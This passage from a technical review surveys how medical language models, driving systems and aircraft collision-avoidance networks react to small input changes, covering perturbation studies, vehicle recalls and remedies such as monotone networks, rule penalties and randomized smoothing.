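*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also changed the format of cases. GPT-4 turned written cases into conversations by playing both doctor and patient, then summarized the patient's answers. Thirty-six medical students and four older models, including GPT-4, gave advice on the different versions.

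The students reacted more strongly than the models to the new formats. When they read summaries, they recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often, while the models' average advice barely changed. The models may have been under-sensitive. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so the summaries may have lacked important facts, in which case the students were right to change their advice. The researchers mention this possibility but did not check whether each summary still contained the important facts.

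For gender and tone, the paper reports the reverse, with models more sensitive than people. This result depends on mutual information, a measure of how well the advice on one version predicts the advice on the other. Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when a model nearly always gives the same advice. Suppose a model recommends self-care for the same two patients out of 100 in both versions. Its answers never change, but its mutual information would be only about 0.10. People who recommend self-care for half the patients and change 10% of their answers would score about 0.37. The models in this test almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or other resource, so their low values do not prove that they changed their advice more often than people did.

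The students' judgments are also a less reliable standard than those of the physicians in the later study. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the differences between versions come from differences between students. Disagreement among students would not by itself explain the large shift towards self-care.

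### Drug names

Exam questions mostly use generic drug names, while patients often use brand names. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians reviewed the altered questions and removed those that the swap had made wrong, ambiguous or illogical, which left 726.

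Swapping brand and generic drug names lowered accuracy by 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. Lack of knowledge does not explain the drop in the larger models, which matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time when asked directly. The researchers suspect that models had memorised exam questions. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, they found passages from 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. If the swap worked by disrupting memorised text, accuracy should have fallen more on MedQA, but it fell more on MedMCQA. This may be because a model might still recognise a heavily copied question despite one changed word.

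Models also choose between brand and generic names in their own replies. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports an exploratory count of replies that named the antidepressant sertraline. The brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5% of them when the user was a clinician and in 35.3% when the user was the patient. A tester who compared replies word for word would count a switch between the two names as a change, although the recommended drug is the same.

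Drug names can also reveal under-sensitivity. Many have standard endings that indicate the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to made-up beginnings to invent drugs such as "dimicillin". They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models often treated the invented drugs as real, even when "non-existent drug" was one of the possible answers. Larger models tended to do this more in the multiple-choice test. Asking the models to reason step by step generally made them more cautious, but they also recognised slightly fewer real drugs.

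The researchers also tested three small models on 653 real drugs by replacing either the beginning or the ending of each name. For 206 drugs (32%), Qwen2.5-7B's answers depended mainly on the ending. A model that relies on endings can attribute one drug's properties to another, and Mo and colleagues found such mix-ups.

A model that tolerates every misspelling may also accept the name of a drug that does not exist. A model should read "amoxicilin" as amoxicillin but flag "dimicillin". A tester can use a pharmacist's list of real drugs to write a rule for each case.

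### Familiar questions with a different answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", leaving the medical facts unchanged. A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, and 68 questions went into the test.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, or six fewer correct answers, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, or 26 fewer. The two models designed to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on familiar patterns. This is plausible, but part of the loss could reflect a harder question, since people may also find it harder to reject every listed answer than to recognise a correct one. The study included no human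 test-takers for comparison.

### Results for newer models

The GPT-4 and GPT-4o results come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, scored 95.6% to 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. These scores leave little room for improvement, but they don't measure how the models respond to reworded questions.

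Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and five other models on 240 cases, first in clean form and then with changes typical of real conversations. GPT-5 and the three other large models recognised urgent cases reliably, reversing only about 5% of their correct answers. They differed more when a patient's story contradicted the laboratory results. GPT-5 then reversed 27% of its correct answers, compared with 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek, though GPT-5's rate is uncertain because it comes from only nine reversals. In one such case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis when the patient firmly denied drinking.

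Unlike an extra space, a denial adds information that a model should take into account. But it takes medical knowledge to recognize that the blood tests should count for more here. Training on medical text did not provide that judgment in this study. A small Qwen model reversed 27% of its correct answers, and a version with extra medical training reversed 50%.

Shen and colleagues also warn that a low flip rate can be misleading. A compressed Qwen model had one of the lowest flip rates but was poor at extracting relevant facts from rambling messages, and they call its judgments "absent, not stable". That goes too far, because the model judged urgency correctly in 39 of 40 clean cases and reversed only one of those answers.

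Kelly and colleagues report results for the models of late 2026. Their questions are everyday puzzles rather than patient messages, so the results are only indirect evidence about medicine, but they allow a comparison between repeating a question and varying it. For the five best models, the table shows the share of questions answered correctly on a single try, the share answered correctly on all four tries, and the share of four-question families with all sixteen answers correct.

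| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at each of four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly vary from run to run, since its score drops by only 0.3 points when it must answer correctly four times in a row. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong in every run, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

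Most of the larger drop in the last column is what one would expect from small error rates adding up over four questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four variants were independent, it would get whole families right 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴), close to the actual 80.5%. The variants may also rename objects or change a picture, and the right answer can change too, so the drop does not prove that rewording confuses the models.

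Some variants did cause errors in many models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced 11 in 324. A tester who had tried only one of those three would probably have missed the problem.

Newer models still fall back on familiar patterns. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the detail the researchers had changed, or it accepted a false premise.

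How much reasoning a user allows can matter as much as which model they choose. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its success rate on whole families of mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points over all tasks when its effort was reduced. A hospital that lowers this setting to save money or time would therefore need to repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same model.

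## Road vehicles and aircraft

A person usually reads a language model's medical advice before acting on it. In a driverless car, each program's output becomes the next one's input, and the last program steers or brakes. Whether a small error does harm therefore depends on what the later programs do with it.

### From sensor to action

In a typical driving system, cameras, radar and laser scanners record the scene, and a detection program finds the objects in it and estimates their type, position and speed. A prediction program then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Finally, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controls carry them out.

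*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reduces sensing and detection to a single formula, the perception error model (PEM), in which W is the real scene and ε is the combined error:

PEM(W) = W + ε

The error can be random noise, a sudden jump (a pedestrian vanishes for one frame) or a bounded bias (a car always appears half a metre too close). Polavaram and colleagues wrote a rule that catches one kind of jump, flagging a stroller that the detector finds near a traffic lane in one frame but not in the next.

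Later stages absorb many brief errors because new data keep arriving. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) assumes that an error affects the next stage at once and then fades. In simplified notation, the rate of resulting errors at time t is

λ(t) = Σ α × exp(−β × (t − t_j))

where t_j is the time of each earlier error, α its immediate effect and β the speed at which the effect fades. If β is 2 per second, an error loses 86% of its effect within a second. But if the detector repeats the error ten times a second, the effects add up to about 5.5 times that of a single error. The exponential form is an assumption, not a measurement. Still, it shows why a single dropped frame is often harmless, while a detector that fails on every frame, perhaps because the car ahead has an unusual colour, is dangerous.

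Prediction tends to amplify errors. If the detector overestimates a neighbouring car's sideways speed by 0.3 m/s, the predicted position after four seconds is off by 1.2 m, about a third of a lane. Formulas that divide by a small number, such as the one for time to collision at a low closing speed, can amplify an error much more.

*SoK* (2025), a review of research on sensor attacks, lists conditions an error must meet to affect a car's movement. The error must change something the planner uses, such as an object's position or the state of a traffic light. Mistaking a van for a truck usually makes no difference if the planner would brake for both. Some errors matter only in certain scenes, and others only in combination. Even a wrong plan is harmless if a later safety override stops it.

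A detector can also help the planner by passing on its uncertainty, for example by reporting a 60% chance of a pedestrian and a 40% chance of a cyclist instead of just "pedestrian". Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two systems that passed on different amounts of this information, and the one that used the uncertainty performed better in complex simulated traffic. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affect its later inputs, so they can show whether an early error grows or the car recovers from it, which a test on fixed images cannot.

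### Changing the colour of the car ahead

Mozumder and colleagues looked for scene features that should be irrelevant to a driving rule but make a network break it. For each rule, they took 100 images on which the network behaved correctly. An image generator made ten versions of each image with one feature changed, which gave 1,000 tests per feature. A vision-language model then described how the failed images differed from their originals. The program grouped similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and used the largest groups to choose more specific changes for the next round. This process also found failures with teal cars, although teal was not on the original list.

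| Rule | Change | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane | That vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | It becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | It becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| | It becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is close ahead | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane, except at intersections | Lighting | 29.1% |
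| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Both | 51.3% |
| Detect large rocks on Mars | Added dust storm | 2.4% |

A failure is only meaningful if the rule still applies to the edited image. According to the researchers' automatic checks, the rule still applied to 93.4% of images overall and 91.3% of the driving images. If 8.7% of the green-car images were invalid and the network failed on every one of them, real failures would still make up 31% of the tests. Under the same assumption, the figure would be only 2% to 3% for blue cars and trucks, so those results are much weaker. This calculation is pessimistic, because the researchers looked at some of the images that the checks had rejected and found that the rule still applied.

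It is unclear why green matters so much. The network may have learned to accelerate when it sees a green light, but the study does not test this. Combining two harmful changes caused more failures in the case of lighting and traffic-light poles, but green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general.

Replacing the whole background caused failures in 64% of tests of the green-light rule and 90% of tests of the rule against steering left, but it never made the network break the rule against accelerating towards a nearby vehicle. The network may be stable with respect to this last rule, or it may slow down and drift left whenever the background is unfamiliar, which would produce the same pattern of results. Recording the steering and acceleration values, as well as whether each rule held, would distinguish these explanations.

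Of the tests the researchers kept, 16.3% failed. They had dropped several combinations of rule and feature that caused no failures in the first round, so the figure probably overstates how often an irrelevant change matters. The driving images also came from a simulator or a generator trained on simulator images.

The Mars images, in contrast, were real photographs from NASA rovers. Adding strong winds or sun glare caused no failures, but adding a dust storm made the network miss large rocks in 2.4% of tests. Unlike a new paint colour, thick dust can hide a rock. A network that misses a hidden rock is not over-sensitive, but a rover that treats the ground as clear is still in danger.

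### Predicting highway traffic with a language model

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, tested the prediction stage. They further trained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on 100,000 examples of traffic that drones filmed on German highways. The model receives a written description of one car's speed, lane, recent path and neighbours. It predicts the car's position over the next four seconds and whether the car will change lanes.

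In 1,000 test cases, a search program could alter one motion value of one neighbouring car, such as its speed or distance, by up to 10%. The table shows the results before and after the most harmful change the search found. The main model had 13 billion parameters.

| Model | Position error after 4 seconds | Lane-change F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.70 m → 0.90 m | 92 → 81 |
| Main model with less training | 0.71 m → 0.75 m | 90 → 84 |
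| Main model with written reasoning | 0.69 m → 0.77 m | 95 → 88 |
| Smaller model (7 billion parameters) | 0.88 m → 0.89 m | 87 → 80 |

For the main model, position error rose by 29% and the F1 score fell by 12%. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. Position error dropped to 0.66 m with these random changes, which suggests that differences of about 0.04 m may be due to chance.

Most of the additional error was sideways. The sideways error grew from 0.62 m to 0.93 m, while the error along the road grew from 0.78 m to 0.86 m. The main model had recognised every car that stayed in its lane, but after the changes it recognised only 76% of them. A driving system that relied on these predictions might brake for lane changes that never happen.

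The most fragile features were the speeds of the cars ahead, ahead on the left and ahead on the right, and the distances to the car behind and the car ahead on the left. Drivers check the same things before changing lanes, so some of the model's reaction may be reasonable. For example, a driver is more likely to overtake a car doing 90 km/h than one doing 100. The researchers compared predictions based on false values with what the car really did under the true ones, so even a perfect predictor would have done worse. This unavoidable loss accounts for an unknown share of the 29%.

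The 10% limit is also not based on sensor error. For a car at 100 km/h, it allows an error of 10 km/h, far more than a working radar normally makes. The experiment is therefore more relevant to tampering, or to a serious fault in data sent from another vehicle, than to everyday noise.

In the version with written reasoning, the model listed notable facts, such as the left lane being free, before making its prediction. After the alterations, its position error rose by 12%, rather than the 29% seen without written reasoning, and the harm was less concentrated in a few features. It still recognised every car that stayed in its lane, but it recognised 70% of left lane changes, compared with 75% without written reasoning. The five-point difference could be chance, but it is a reason to check each type of error separately before treating written reasoning as a remedy.

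The smaller model lost little accuracy in position because it was already less accurate than the main model. After the alterations, the two performed about equally. Training the main model for fewer steps barely reduced its performance on ordinary data and made it less sensitive to the alterations, although a second training run might give a different result. Wang and Liu did not connect any of these models to a planner, so the study does not show whether a car would have driven differently.

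### Why experts could check ACAS Xu

Aircraft collision avoidance is an easier problem for researchers because its networks have few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. Many aircraft carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor is ACAS X, and the version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turning left or right.

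ACAS X originally looked up its advice in a table that scores each possible manoeuvre in each situation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, explain that even a table for ACAS Xu with about 180 times fewer entries takes up over 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

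There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 internal units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten safety properties of the networks. One property, which tests for under-sensitivity, is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

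With only five inputs, an expert can describe a dangerous situation as five ranges, whereas no set of ranges for individual pixels means "an aircraft straight ahead". A verifier can also split the problem into a manageable number of smaller cases. Halving each of the five ranges produces 32 cases, but if the same is done for every pixel in a 100-by-100 image, the number of cases has more than 3,000 digits.

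The early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still includes these checks as 186 separate tasks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still recommend the wrong turn in a situation that none of them covers.

### Aviation networks in 2026

Christensen and colleagues avoided the need for such properties by checking every entry in the table. They used two open-source versions of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. After training the networks, they compared each network's advice with the table's and stored every mismatch in a small correction table, which the software checks before using a network.

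| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network advice that matched the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory, including corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system gives the right advice in every listed situation if the table is right. Both versions would fit on current hardware, but they are much simpler than the real system. For instance, the version for turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

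The guarantee also applies only to the listed situations. Real measurements fall between them, and the software rounds each one to the nearest entry. The table for turns has 41 values for each angle, spaced 9 degrees apart on average, so two bearings that differ by a fraction of a degree can round to different entries and lead to different advice. The original system reduces such jumps by interpolating between entries. An earlier French design came with a proof that its network agreed with the table across continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single moment in the encounter.

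Directions of 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, but the numbers differ by 358. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump makes the turning networks harder to train. The final figures leave this uncertain, because the turning networks were correct more often than the climbing networks, which have no angles as inputs.

Proofs are much harder for networks that process images, such as those that detect runways. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of exact proofs at a few thousand neurons. That limit is too low for very small changes to an image, since the leading verifier settles most such cases on larger image classifiers. But these changes are far smaller than those an aircraft would encounter. One task in the 2026 competition moves an indoor robot's camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a greatly scaled-down object detector that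 takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of collision-avoidance tools that found none was both complete and able to handle large networks. Developers have fitted a few networks, such as one that classifies runway signs, into conventional aviation processes for medium-criticality software. Those processes are not sufficient for more critical functions.

### What recalls and incident reports show

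Recent recalls in the United States mostly concern cars that did not react to something important. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo robotaxis drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the company updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but that the violations continued.

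In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was on all its cars. The fix was evidently incomplete, but it may have helped, because the later incidents cover almost a year of driving and the figures do not show how many stopped buses the cars waited for. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

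In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Those cars had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Two more recalls followed in November, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet. Days earlier, California had barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways because, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police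 car that was holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

A stop arm, a closure sign or a raised hand takes up little of a camera image but completely changes what the car should do. These incidents therefore look like under-sensitivity, but the reports do not show which stage failed. The detector may have missed the stop arm, or the planner may have misjudged what to do after the arm was detected. Testing the detector alone would catch only the first fault.

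The tests by Mozumder and colleagues would not catch either one, because they change features that should make no difference. The researchers warn against turning a school bus into a sedan when testing a rule about school buses, since the rule would no longer apply. To find the fault in the recalls, a tester would have to keep the bus, change only the position of its stop arm and check that the car's action changes.

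Laboratory failure rates do not translate directly into failure rates on the road. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) added difficult images to the test data for a stop-sign recogniser, and its measured performance fell. They had chosen the images to expose weaknesses, so the new score measures performance on hard cases rather than on an average drive.

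The same applies to the 39.7% failure rate for green cars. If 2% of the cars ahead were green and the simulator result held on real roads, the network would break the rule because of a green car in about 0.8% of close encounters. Dangerous movements could be much rarer, because radar measures distance regardless of colour and a separate emergency brake might stop the car.

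## Building domain knowledge into models and input checks

Besides adding backups such as an emergency brake, designers can change the model's inputs, its training data or its structure, or check its output before anything acts on it. Each remedy has drawbacks, and several can make an over-sensitive model under-sensitive.

### Changing the inputs

The easiest remedy is often a better formula. Once someone who knows the task has spotted the problem, replacing time to collision with its inverse, or a drug dose with its logarithm, takes almost no work. Similarly, the jump between directions of 179 and −179 degrees disappears if a network receives each direction's sine and cosine, which are nearly the same for both directions.

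Designers can also remove a fragile feature. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, do this for images by multiplying each input by 0 or 1:

x_masked = x ⊙ m

The mask m flags an input with a 0 if it has a steep slope, an unstable influence, or a strong influence that a second, well-trained network does not share. No expert takes part, so an error in the second network can carry over to the first. Training penalises the slopes of the flagged inputs. The paper's formula for the smallest harmful change treats those slopes as zero, although its conditions only require them to be small. If 1,000 flagged inputs each keep a slope of 0.01, changing each by 0.03 in the harmful direction still moves the score by 0.3.

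Removing a feature also removes the information it provides. For example, a ward alarm that doesn't use potassium measurements is unaffected by laboratory errors in them, but it also can't detect a dangerous potassium level.

A second measurement keeps the information. In the earlier example, potassium had to read 0.2 mmol/L too high to set off the alarm. Given the variation measured in healthy people in Madrid, the chance of that is about 19%. Averaging two tests of the same tube lowers the chance only to 16%, because it reduces instrument error but not biological variation.

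Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause such as fog, that rises to about 0.11%. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) object to duplicate sensors in medical devices because a shared cause can make them fail together and because they add complexity.

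### Training on realistic variations

If an expert knows how inputs vary in practice, developers can add those variations to the training data without changing the labels. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried this with ten network designs that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They replaced part of the training set with images that were noisy, blurred, rotated, tilted or higher in contrast.

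Replacing 20% of the training images with images showing one kind of variation left the networks' error rate on ordinary X-rays at about the original 15.3%. The networks also stayed accurate on test images with the same variation. Replacing 80% or more could raise the error rate on ordinary X-rays by over three percentage points.

In a harder test, each image could have up to five variations at once. Networks trained on a mixture in which half the images were unaltered had error rates 9.9 percentage points lower than ordinary networks on the X-rays and 5.2 points lower on breast ultrasound images. All ten network designs must have improved on the X-rays, because the p-value of 0.000977 (1 in 1,024) is the lowest the statistical test can give with ten pairs of networks.

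These gains may be larger than a hospital would see, because blur and contrast had the same strength in training and testing. The COVID-19 models of Campagner and colleagues had the same advantage with their simulated noise. The rotations went up to 90 degrees in either direction, which is a strange range for chest X-rays, and a radiographer could have suggested a narrower one.

### Models with a guaranteed direction

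Adding training examples makes an error less likely but does not rule it out. A monotone model can rule out one kind of error, because its score can never fall when a chosen feature rises.

In a neural network built from units such as max(0, x), non-negative weights are enough to ensure that raising an input never lowers the score. Suppose one unit computes h = max(0, 2K + L − 10) from potassium K and lactate L, and the score is 0.5h. The weights 2, 1 and 0.5 are all positive, so raising potassium or lactate can't lower the score. With lactate at 1, for example, raising potassium from 5 to 6 raises h from 1 to 3 and the score from 0.5 to 1.5.

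*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives the general proof. If x₁ ≤ x₂ and all the weights W are non-negative, then Wx₁ + b ≤ Wx₂ + b. A function σ that never decreases preserves this order:

σ(Wx₁ + b) ≤ σ(Wx₂ + b)

The same step applies to every later layer. To keep a weight from being negative, the software can store any number ŵ during training and use ŵ² as the weight. If a higher value of an input should lower the risk, the designer reverses that input's sign.

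Archer and Wang built networks of this kind in 1993, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). They have a drawback with today's most common unit, max(0, x). Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that such a network can fit only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It cannot represent a risk that climbs steeply and then levels off. The remedy is to alternate the unit with its mirror image, as in

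1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x))

This function is 0 for negative x, then rises to 1 and stays there. Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers built on this principle can approximate any monotone function.

Software for decision trees can also enforce a direction by rejecting splits that would violate it. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, used this method to predict whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. They first trained a model without constraints, then made one feature at a time worse for each patient. Predicted risk fell in 74.3% of cases when they raised the tumour stage, and in 90.2% when they added carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease.

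They then constrained seven features, including stage, so that a worse value could never lower the predicted risk. This removed every violation, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.718 to 0.723. Such constraints often don't reduce accuracy, because many different models fit the same data about equally well. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians about which features should have a fixed direction, then found the same with data from 85,432 American prostate cancer patients.

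But the bladder cancer model did not learn that a higher stage is worse. With the constraint in place, stage dropped to 17th of 18 predictors in influence and carcinoma in situ to last. The model satisfied the rule "risk must not fall" by barely using either feature, so it would probably fail a test that required a minimum rise in risk.

A constraint can also be useful when it isn't based on expert knowledge. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) imposed a monotonicity constraint on internal layers of a small language model that summarises text. The model resisted attacks better but fitted ordinary text slightly less well.

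### Symmetries and slope limits

If a known change should never matter, designers can build the invariance in. A program that must give the same score to an image and its mirror image can run the model on both and average the results:

g(x) = [f(x) + f(mirror of x)] / 2

If the model scores an image 0.80 and its mirror image 0.60, both receive the average, 0.70. The invariance is exact, even for images unlike any in the training data, and requires one extra run of the model. It also rules out some correct answers. A few people have their heart on the right side of the chest, and a model that treats left and right alike could not use that difference to detect the condition.

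Slope limits are less specific, since they restrict the reaction to every small change. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, enforce limits of this form for all possible pairs of inputs:

if no input differs by more than δ, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Proving this directly for a large network would take too long, so they clip the network's internal values between an upper and a lower bound, each computed by a much simpler model. A verifier checks only the simple models and the final layer, and training continues until the verifier can prove that no pair breaks the rule.

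They tested the method on recognising handwritten zeros. Under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 66.8%. The constrained networks averaged 95.9% on clean images and 92.2% under attack. For 90.6% of images, their answer was correct and provably stable. Only about a tenth of the digits are zeros, so a program that always answered "not zero" would almost match that last figure, being right and perfectly stable about 90% of the time.

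A slope limit can also make a model miss a real danger, as with the earlier prescription checker that misses a tenfold overdose. Francobaldi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the curve y = x³. After they halved the largest change allowed over a short distance, the model could follow the curve where it was flat but not where it was steepest.

Requiring a model's output to move in one direction hides changes in the same way when the true relationship does not. Another test required the output to rise with x for functions such as y = x + 4 sin(0.8x), which falls from about 6.2 to 1.7 as x goes from 2.4 to 5.5. A monotone model has to stay level or rise across that drop. Similarly, requiring predicted risk to rise with blood pressure would hide the danger of very low pressure.

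### Penalties for breaking an expert rule

Some expert rules involve several features and the system's own action, so a fixed direction cannot express them. Developers can instead add a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this for the artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and pumps insulin automatically. They trained monitors to recognise unsafe commands to the pump. Twelve rules describe such commands. For example, cutting insulin is unsafe when glucose is above target and rising while the insulin still active in the body is falling. In simplified notation, the loss is

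loss = ordinary loss + w × |y − r|

where y is the monitor's prediction, r is 1 if a command matches any of the unsafe patterns and 0 otherwise, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If a rule marks a command as unsafe, the monitor predicts 0.2 and w is 0.5, the penalty is 0.4.

The researchers simulated 20 patients with two control programs. They disturbed the monitors' inputs with random noise and with deliberate attacks, and measured robustness error, which is in effect a flip rate. Adding the rules cut this error by up to 54.2% on average under attack and by up to 22.2% under noise. These are relative reductions, so a 54.2% cut would lower a flip rate of 20% to about 9%.

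The table gives the F1 scores on undisturbed data, before and after the rules were part of training.

| Monitor | First control program | Second control program |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone, no learning | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Simple network | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.90 |

The paper's conclusion that domain knowledge improved robustness without sacrificing accuracy holds for the simple network but not for the LSTM, which lost 0.07 and 0.05. The LSTM without rules was the best monitor on undisturbed data and the LSTM with rules was the best under attack, so the choice depends on the conditions the device will operate in. The noise was set as a fraction of each signal's overall spread, not from the measured error of a glucose sensor.

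The later KnowSafe system also corrects the pump's commands. If it predicts that glucose will enter a dangerous range, it plans a return to safe levels and the doses needed to achieve it, using expert rules at every step. In simulation, KnowSafe prevented the hazard in 92.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for a method using only rules and 52.7% for one using only data. This is good evidence for combining rules with data. However, the simulated patients ate no meals and took no exercise, and the main experiments assumed correct sensor readings, so the result provides little evidence about input sensitivity.

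A penalty can still leave a model free to break the rule. Sartor and colleagues point out that developers usually apply penalties only to training examples, so the effect may not extend to unusual cases. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, compare a penalty with a strict alternative. The penalty, called semantic loss, is

−log(probability that the outputs satisfy the rule)

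One of their examples is the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, drive forward". Suppose a network assigns these three statements independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The chance of breaking the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.36, so the penalty is −log(0.64), or about 0.45. The strict version sets the probability of the forbidden combination to zero and divides the probabilities of the other combinations by 0.64, which raises the probability of driving forward from 50% to 78%.

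### Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

Expert rules offer little protection against an attacker who searches for harmful combinations of tiny changes. Adversarial training puts the same search into the training process:

minimise the average of [ the largest loss over all changes up to ε ]

In adversarial training, the software looks for the change to each example that increases the loss most, then adjusts the model to answer correctly despite that change. In 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this lowered the error rate on altered images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

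The search slows training, and a better search may find changes that training missed. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that attackers have a computational advantage over defenders, and that common robustness measures are poor predictors of performance under real attacks.

Protection against one perturbation may also fail to transfer to another. Chuah and colleagues trained a version of their X-ray networks on adversarial images in which each pixel changed only slightly. This version did better than an ordinary network on noisy and high-contrast images, but its errors rose in much the same way as the ordinary network's when images were rotated, tilted or blurred. A rotation can change many pixels by far more than the attack did, so there was little reason to expect the training to protect against it. The study did not test whether training on one natural variation, such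 as blur, helps with another, such as rotation.

Randomized smoothing adds a guarantee. Instead of running a model once, the software runs it many times with fresh random noise on every input and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius R is 0.58.

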